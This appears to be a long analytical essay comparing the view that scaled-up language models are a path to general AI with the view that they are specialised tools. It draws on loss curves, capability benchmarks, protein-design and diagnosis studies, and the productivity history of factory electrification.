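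A scaling law does not give dates, because it describes how one training recipe performs at different sizes, and researchers keep changing the recipe. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from the company's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The later line covers less than a year at one company, so its slope could easily change. The acceleration supports the path view because progress has been faster than the old trend implied, but it also weakens that view because nobody extending the old trend would have predicted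 it.

### Why lower loss is not the same as skill at a job

Loss is an average over all the text in a test set, so an unimportant token counts as much as the dose in a prescription. A model could lower its loss by getting better at guessing names and turns of phrase without becoming safer with doses. A job also involves finding information, acting on it over hours or days, and noticing mistakes, while loss measures only one prediction at a time.

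Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan demonstrates this with figures for OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
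|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores below o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capabilities but not a maximum.

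Reinforcement learning is also behind much of the recent acceleration. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the public index, the best score on it has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and tested which curve best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it.

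### Algorithms and computing power

If progress depended mainly on larger training runs, shortages of chips and electricity would eventually slow it. But Kaplan reports that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had typically estimated more, so forecasts that used those estimates overstated compute's contribution.

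*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) had already estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result would fall to a sixth of today's amount in one year and a thirty-sixth in two. In the scaling law above, a sixfold gain has the same effect as six times the compute and lowers the loss by about 9%. Compute still matters, partly because researchers need it to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

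*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, disputes that learning algorithms have improved so quickly. It argues that, apart from the Transformer (the network design behind current language models), improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The post counts methods for handling long documents separately, and it credits cheaper running costs mostly to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

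This disagreement is partly about what to call an algorithm, but it still matters to the path view. An improvement in how networks learn should help with nearly every task, whereas one that comes from carefully prepared training material may help mainly with tasks that resemble that material. Distillation can make a hospital's model cheaper to run, but it requires that someone has already built a better model.

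### Whether a barrier lies ahead

Nobody can directly confirm that there is no barrier to general capability. The best evidence against one is that models have kept passing the points where people expected them to stop. One measure of this progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

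Anthropic also says the trend could end if more data and compute don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or if chips or electricity run short. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. But it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a barrier is most likely to appear in the abilities that are hardest to measure.

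Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus are the best-known researchers who think that AGI is possible but that scaling language models is the wrong way to reach it. Each has proposed an alternative.

LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, set out his approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He thinks text contains too little information about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. He wants systems to learn a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions in an abstract form. A robot about to lift a cup would predict that the cup will move with its hand, without predicting every reflection on the glaze. It could then test several sequences of actions in the model and carry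 out the best one.

He also argues that mistakes must pile up when a model produces one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

Yann LeCun has argued that errors compound as a language model generates text. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is P = (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001, P is about 37% after 1,000 tokens and under 1% after 5,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors can't be corrected, and agents often recover from them. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, sees an error and goes back to fix it. If the formula described these models, tasks that take a person twelve hours would be almost impossible for them. LeCun's case for world models is stronger for physical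 work, such as moving a patient from a bed to a chair, where text is a poor substitute for experience.

Chollet bases his objection on a distinction between skill and intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. Developers can give a system skill by training it on enough data, so a high score on a familiar kind of test is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet created the ARC puzzles to distinguish the two. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. He favours combining neural networks with a search through short programs, so that a system could build a new method from a few examples.

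GPT-6 Astra's 99% on ARC-AGI-3 seriously challenges the claim that models trained in the current way cannot solve unfamiliar puzzles. It is less of a challenge to Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the score alone does not show how much training the model needed. A new clerk can learn a ward's odd rule about bed allocation from one explanation and remember it the following week. GPT-5 failed at this kind of learning, scoring zero for storing long-term memories.

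Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expected unreliability to hold AI back. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) argued that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that AI needs to combine them with symbols (explicit rules, variables and stored facts). Measured capabilities have since risen faster instead of stalling, but his proposed remedy has fared better than his prediction. Current agents write and run programs, query databases and check proofs with software, and Marcus argued in 2025 that models that rely on such tools had vindicated the hybrid approach.

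Supporters of the path view count the same tools as progress along their own route, so the dispute now depends partly on what "this route" includes. If it means only ever larger pretraining runs, the critics were largely right, and GPT-4.5's score below o3 is evidence for them. Their case has weakened considerably since 2022 if the route also includes reinforcement learning, tools and whatever else developers add to neural networks.

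The same ambiguity affects a survey that sceptics often quote. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who responded, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That was an informed opinion about the methods of the time, but it is now old. OpenAI released o3 a month later. Models could then manage tasks that take a person an hour or two at most, and AI has since begun solving hard open problems in mathematics. Developers have also changed their methods, so AGI could still come from the same laboratories even if the respondents were right about scaling the approaches of early 2025.

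### The research feedback loop

AI research is itself a kind of cognitive work. If AI makes researchers faster, they build better AI sooner, and that AI speeds them up further. This loop can run at very different strengths. Suppose one improvement takes T₁ months and makes research s times as fast, while the next improvement takes d times as much work because the easy ideas have gone. The next improvement then takes

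T₂ = T₁ × d/s

With T₁ = 12 months, s = 1.5 and d = 1.2, the next improvement takes 9.6 months and the one after that about 7.7, so progress accelerates. With d = 1.8, AI helps just as much, but the intervals lengthen from 12 months to 14.4 and then 17.3 because the problems get harder faster than AI's help grows.

AI companies already use their models heavily. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower.

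Speeding up coding can speed up AI progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need compute, and some progress comes from spending more on training and data.

METR examined Anthropic directly in October 2026 and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Faster development could also come from more staff or more chips, so the finding doesn't show that AI itself doubled the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.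 Outsiders therefore can't check how much AI is speeding up its own development, which is the part of the path view that matters most for how soon general capability arrives.

### TasteVal

If AI takes over the coding, progress depends more on "research taste", the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the design and interpretation of experiments separately from coding, using eight tasks of the kind that AI developers face. In a sample task that is not part of the test, the goal is to select 500 million tokens from 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

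The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same Coder and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

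The "compute multiplier" measures efficiency as the expert's chip time divided by the model's chip time to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 with an expert. The multiplier for leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

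The quality of the final results, measured against the experts and ignoring compute, doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models are improving much faster at reaching a good result with fewer experiments than at reaching better results. Efficiency alone still helps a laboratory that is short of chips, but it is not the same as making discoveries that experts would miss.

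None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The tasks also had quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result.

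TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems, and they do worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

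How much this gap matters depends on how fast it closes. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. The share of simulations in which better taste alone kept progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. In an economic model they also tried, the loop sustained itself under most plausible parameter values if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop sustained itself only under the more favourable values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

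### *AI 2027* as an argument

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, shows what a strong loop would look like. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained its reasoning in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the story, AI makes software progress at a fictional company 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. A year later, AI has almost fully automated coding there. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. This takes the company from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, in about a year.

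The loop is why the last step is so short. Lifland said that when the team began writing, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought models were already very good at most things other than long tasks with many steps. On that view, developers mainly had to train that one ability, and automated research would produce much of the remaining progress. This requires s in the formula above to stay well above d through several rounds of improvement, even though a laboratory can't multiply its chips as quickly as its AI researchers.

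Lifland explained that he and his coauthors tried to make the main developments the most probable ones, then added details that were each unlikely. Kokotajlo's median forecast was close to the scenario's dates when the writing began but had moved later by publication. A reader can therefore reject the date, China's theft of the company's model and both endings, and still accept the central claim that automated research could compress years of progress into months.

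That claim is vulnerable when it comes to choosing what to work on, where the evidence from TASTE and from Hall and Myers is least favourable to AI. If people have to keep making those choices, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in a single year is much harder to believe. Anthropic points out that progress would still speed up, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and each researcher could direct far more of that work than before.

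## Whether one general system can replace many specialised ones

Hospitals and laboratories already run many task-specific systems. Supporters of the tools view expect these systems to remain the better choice wherever work must be dependable, because a developer can train each one on the right data and test it thoroughly on a single job. Supporters of the path view expect general-purpose models to take over these jobs one by one, until a buyer needs one model instead of dozens.

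Protein research is a good place to compare the two predictions, because general and specialised models now attempt the same tasks there and laboratories can check the answers.

### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists divide the work of designing one among several specialised models. RFdiffusion generates a new shape, and SolubleMPNN proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into it. ESMFold2, a newer counterpart to AlphaFold, then predicts how that chain would fold, so that researchers can drop bad candidates before paying to make them.

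OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can do part of the work of protein design using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five human proteins. Onava, a partner company, made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, counts 18 for IL-17A and only one for TrkA.

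GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and ESMFold2 and another specialised model, Boltz-2, filtered the candidates before any reached the laboratory. The 10.9% is therefore the models' combined score and doesn't show how GPT-6.2 would have done alone.

The original RFdiffusion paper of 2023 reported a 19% success rate on five targets, including IL-7Rα, which OpenAI also used. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this figure with OpenAI's and gives OpenAI's reply that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and on what they count as binding. The reply is fair, since a team that tests only its hundred best designs will usually report a higher rate than one that tests its thousand best. Even so, the experiment gives no evidence that GPT-6.2 outperforms a three-year-old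 specialised model at this task.

The model did much better when it started from a known structure and only had to write a new chain for it. Of those designs, 85% bound for the target MDM2 and 62% for VEGF-A. Starting from a known structure let the model skip the hardest part of the problem, which is finding a shape that fits.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialists on computer benchmarks, where the results point in both directions.

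| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required feature (MotifBench) | 43.7% (unreleased OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein (PoseBusters) | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure from its chain (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 (best unreleased OpenAI model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

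GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on MotifBench, and the model that leads there is not available outside OpenAI. OpenAI also warns that some scores may partly reflect memorisation, because the test structures were public. The gap is widest in the last row, where a score above 0.5 usually means that a prediction has the right overall fold. An average of 0.38 is therefore of little use to a biologist who can run ESMFold2 instead.

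### Memory and training data

In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave general models, working as coding agents, a fixed time to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of known proteins and much worse without them. Looking up a protein's relatives is sensible, and human experts do it too, but it helps least with unfamiliar proteins, for which a prediction would be most valuable.

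Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a popular argument that specialised models are obsolete. One piece of evidence is a test in which general models beat the best automated methods from the early years of CASP, a long-running contest in protein structure prediction. That is progress, but a buyer today would be choosing between a general model and ESMFold2, which is far better than the early CASP winners.

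The best evidence for the path view comes from a narrower task, predicting the next amino acid in a chain. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins. Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid better than every open protein language model tested. It failed when Tu shuffled the chains, so it had learned something about the order of amino acids. It also succeeded with 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

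Here a general-purpose model has completely taken over a specialist's task. Tu concludes that it could do so because Anthropic trained it on large numbers of protein sequences, and he found no sign of the same skill in the GPT-6.2 models. On this account, general ability was not enough, and a developer had to choose to include protein data. Developers can do the same for any field with large public databases, but not for a hospital's unpublished rules about bed allocation.

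The same data can instead go into a specialised model that uses a general method. OpenAI did this earlier with GPT-4b micro, a language model for proteins, and found scaling laws like those for ordinary text. In November 2026 the start-up SimpleX released a preview of Tetra-1, which alternates between reasoning in words and generating protein structures. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 and AlphaFold 3 on public tests of unfamiliar structures, according to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026). If that lead lasts, the best system for structure prediction will be a specialised one with much of its design taken from general systems.

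### General models that operate specialised ones

Anthropic had a higher success rate in protein design than OpenAI in August 2026 by letting Claude use specialised models freely. Claude designed at least one protein that bound for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22% to 35%. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, explains that Claude ran RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN, ESMFold and several other models that protein designers already use. Its instructions of about 30,000 tokens described which tools to use, how designs tend to fail and which scores to trust.

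Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, had wondered how Claude could beat human experts who had the same tools. He now credits ESMFold2, a tool that was only a few months old and that few designers had adopted for scoring candidates. The people who wrote Claude's instructions had told it to use ESMFold2, so Claude did not choose the tool itself.

Claude took over the job of the person who operates the tools. This is valuable because a biologist with little experience of protein design can now run a campaign by describing the goal in plain language. But the laboratory needs every one of its specialised models as much as before, so this is a different kind of replacement from the one the path view predicts.

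The work was also expensive. The 15 targets together took 12,500 hours of H100 chip time, or about $37,500 at an illustrative $3 an hour, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost another $100,000 or more.

Specialised systems have the greatest advantage in speed and cost when the same calculation is repeated thousands of times. Google DeepMind's GenCast, a 2024 weather model trained on decades of atmospheric records, produces a 15-day global forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. There is little reason for a general-purpose agent to work through the physics of a forecast itself when it could run GenCast and explain the result.

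### Diagnosis

Breadth is an advantage in medical diagnosis, because patients do not arrive already sorted by specialty. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, weighing what each test is likely to reveal against its price.

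The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet and 22% for doctors who could not. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%. The Korean report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives these figures, but not the description of the emergency cases. It also gives Microsoft's estimate that the system cut testing costs to between a half and a third of those with existing systems.

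The gap between 22% and 36% shows how much the doctors' scores depend on the rules set for them. Microsoft's earlier test of the system was even harsher on doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that it compared the system's score of 85% with 19.9% for 21 doctors who had no reference books, search engines or colleagues. The new comparison is fairer, but the doctors were still generalists working alone, and hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The result on typical emergency cases, where the lead is smaller, is more relevant to most wards.

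EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that a simulation cannot show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

MAI-DxO is a specialised layer around a general-purpose model, so it is hard to count as a success for either kind of system alone, though the details favour the general model. Microsoft tried the layer with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got the best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) says that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel added some more. A hospital with such a layer could improve it by swapping in the next model, as the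 path view predicts.

However, the study did not compare MAI-DxO with any specialised medical AI. When a diagnostic system orders a mammogram, someone or something still has to read it, and the AI that helped radiologists find more cancers in the Swedish trial was task-specific.

### Mathematics

The clearest success for the path view is in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later a version of its general-purpose Gemini model reached gold-medal standard. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 research problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month.

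OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), which means it made publishable progress on about 9% of them. That rate is remarkably high for open problems, but a hospital could not use a system that failed so often at writing discharge letters. Mathematicians lose little from the failures if they can identify the successes, and about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof (Xena Project, November 2026).

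Few other jobs come with such a check. The blogger kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents, because the theorem already states exactly what counts as success and mathematicians have spent decades examining the statement. In other fields, someone has to write that specification, which can take more effort than the work itself. By kruer's informal estimate, chip design typically takes about three specification and testing engineers for every designer.

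That essay also claims that models generalise only to tasks close to their training, which is harder to accept after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The result doesn't weaken the point about specifications. That point is also a better argument for the tools view than raw accuracy, because a specialised system's job is usually narrow enough that it is practical to write down what a correct answer looks like.

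### Whole jobs and the Remote Labor Index

An employer wants finished work, which may need a dozen different skills. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures whether AI agents can produce it. The researchers collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about eleven and a half hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

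The best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Nobody would build a task-specific system for work this varied, so the rise is strong evidence that general models can take over work that specialised AI never reached. An employer who delegated all these projects to Fable 5.2 would still have to reject or repair nearly six in ten.

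Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures of the 2025 agents into overlapping groups. Nearly half of the submissions were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Some had corrupt or unusable files, such as empty videos, or parts that contradicted one another, such as a house whose appearance changed from one drawing to the next. In many cases the agent had not noticed the fault. A professional who notices such a fault will fix it before the client sees the work.

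The mix of failures has probably changed as scores have risen, but newer agents still check their own work poorly. Zheng found in December 2026 that coding agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts at a protein structure. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a related weakness in TasteVal, where it failed to repeat experiments.

### Ten steps at 95%

High scores on single steps can coexist with low scores on whole jobs. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody catches them. The whole job then succeeds with probability

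P = pⁿ

If a job has ten stages and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. LeCun applied the same arithmetic to tokens, but it is more realistic for the stages of a job, since a wrong figure in stage two can easily reach stage nine unnoticed.

The formula may also explain why the Remote Labor Index rose so abruptly. If every project consisted of ten independent steps, a 2.5% pass rate would imply about 69% success per step, 21% would imply 86%, and 41.3% would imply 92%. An agent that improved from 86% to 92% per step would score only slightly higher on a test of single steps but finish about twice as many jobs. On this model, dependable work is still some way off, because finishing 90% of jobs would require about 99% success per step, which means cutting errors from roughly eight per hundred steps to one.

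Real errors are not independent. If they cluster in a few difficult jobs, more jobs will be error-free, and the overall success rate will be higher than the formula predicts.

Checking changes the sum more. Suppose a check catches a share c of the errors at each step, never rejects good work, and sends each failed step back for one more attempt. The success rate per step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × p

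With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, p′ is 98.8%, and the ten-step job succeeds about 89% of the time. The table compares this with other arrangements, each allowing one repeat.

| Checking | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A coin toss at each step decides whether to repeat it | 60% |
| A perfect check at the end, with the whole job repeated if it fails | 84% |
| A check at each step that catches 80% of errors | 89% |
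| A perfect check at each step | 98% |

Checking by coin toss doesn't improve the results because it rejects good work as often as bad, and an agent that judges its own attempts barely better than chance gains little more. Checking early also means less repeated work. With the perfect final check, the agent redoes an average of four steps per job, while the 80% check at each step adds less than half a step, though the checks themselves also require resources.

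This gives a hospital a reason to keep some specialised systems even after a general-purpose model matches them. Suppose the model prepares prescriptions in ten steps, and an older program checks the doses and other entries and catches 80% of errors. If the hospital retires the program and has the model check its own work, the model may repeat the misreading that caused the mistake. If it catches only 40% of its own errors, the share of prescriptions with every step right would fall from 89% to 73%, even though the model prepares each step as accurately as before. ESMFold2 played a similar role in both protein experiments, where it judged designs that a general model had helped to produce.

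## How quickly capability turns into use

Even a model that could do every step of a job would change little in a hospital that kept its old forms, staffing and rules. Supporters of the tools view and the path view disagree about how long these take to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, while many supporters of the path view expect it to take years.

Economists study this question through *general-purpose technologies*, such as the steam engine and electricity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes a definition in which such a technology has wide scope for improvement, suits a broad range of uses and products, and combines well with other technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, suggests that AI fits a similar description. Users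 have to work out most of the applications of such a technology themselves, so the benefits can come long after the invention.

### Factory electrification

The best-known example of such a delay comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1990 he tried to explain why computers had spread widely without an obvious rise in productivity by comparing them with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Pethokoukis (2023) quotes his figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1881, yet in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. David's main explanation was that owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked.

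*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes those plants. One steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Engineers then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, which made the shafts unnecessary.

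Unit drive saved some energy, but its main benefit was letting managers arrange machines in the order the work was done. Factories could be single-storey and lightly built because the walls no longer had to support the shafts. Managers could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

The gains appeared in the 1920s. For about three decades before then, output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Devine's figures show that output per unit of capital alone fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years.

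Motors were only one cause of the surge. Utility electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices, and employers began hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Anyone who credits the whole surge to electricity will expect too much from AI alone. A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing roughly what the Taftville mill did when it installed motors and changed little else.

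### The productivity J-curve

The wait may look worse in official statistics than it really is. Economists measure *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, and calculate its growth as

g(A) = g(Y) − α × g(K) − (1 − α) × g(L)

Here g(Y), g(K) and g(L) are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is capital's share of income. The result is only as accurate as the measures of output and capital. New procedures, staff training and reorganised records are a kind of capital, but national accounts measure them poorly.

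*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this unmeasured capital distorts productivity statistics. While firms are investing in it, their staff seem to produce less. Later the capital helps to raise output, and the statistics overstate productivity because they never counted the investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

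Suppose a hospital department has 100 staff who provide 100 units of care a year. For one year, ten of them redesign its procedures around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the department has also produced new procedures. The ten then return to their usual work, and output rises to 108. Measured productivity has now grown by 20% in a year, but it is only 8% above where it started, and part of that 8% is a return on the ten staff-years spent on the redesign.

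Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that, after correcting for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The correction is large, but it concerns an earlier technology and does not measure the hidden investment that accompanies AI.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, thinks some firms are now in the dip. He told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that these firms have assigned many people to work out how to use AI but have little extra output so far. Most firms have yet to use AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained substantially. Furman expects the firms in the dip to come out of it.

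Some AI projects with poor early figures may never produce gains, since a failed project also takes up staff time and produces nothing at first. The J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, shows how poor early figures can precede large gains, but it can't identify which projects will deliver them. A hospital could at least measure its investment by recording the hours it spends on introducing AI separately from the hours it spends on patients.

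### When AI does part of the work

Even after a successful reorganisation, the work that AI leaves to people limits the gain. Gwern used Amdahl's law to explain why human approval slows an agent down, and the law also applies to whole jobs. The overall speedup is S = 1 / [h + (1 − h)/k], where h is the share of the work left to people and k is how many times faster AI does the rest.

If AI does 60 minutes of a 100-minute job ten times faster, those 60 minutes shrink to six and the whole job takes 46 minutes, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the other 40 minutes of work would remain, so the job would be only 2.5 times faster.

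| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is ten times faster at its part, giving it more of the job usually helps more than making it faster still. The remaining human work also becomes more important. In the 46-minute job, people's work takes 40 minutes, or 87% of the time, so a shortage of the staff who do it now delays almost everything.

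The limit would disappear if AI could also do the other 40% at the same speed, making the whole job ten times faster. This is why people who hold the two views can use the same formula and expect such different economies. A manager can also raise the limit without better AI, by dropping a step that is no longer needed or by having people and the AI do their parts at the same time.

Most definitions of AGI cover cognitive work, so AGI in that sense would remove only some of the limits on how quickly capability turns into use. A nurse would still have to turn a patient in bed, and a bacterial culture could still take two days to grow. If the law required a doctor's signature, that step would remain however good the AI was. Robots, faster tests and new laws could remove these limits too, but each has its own timetable.

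### How much people use AI now

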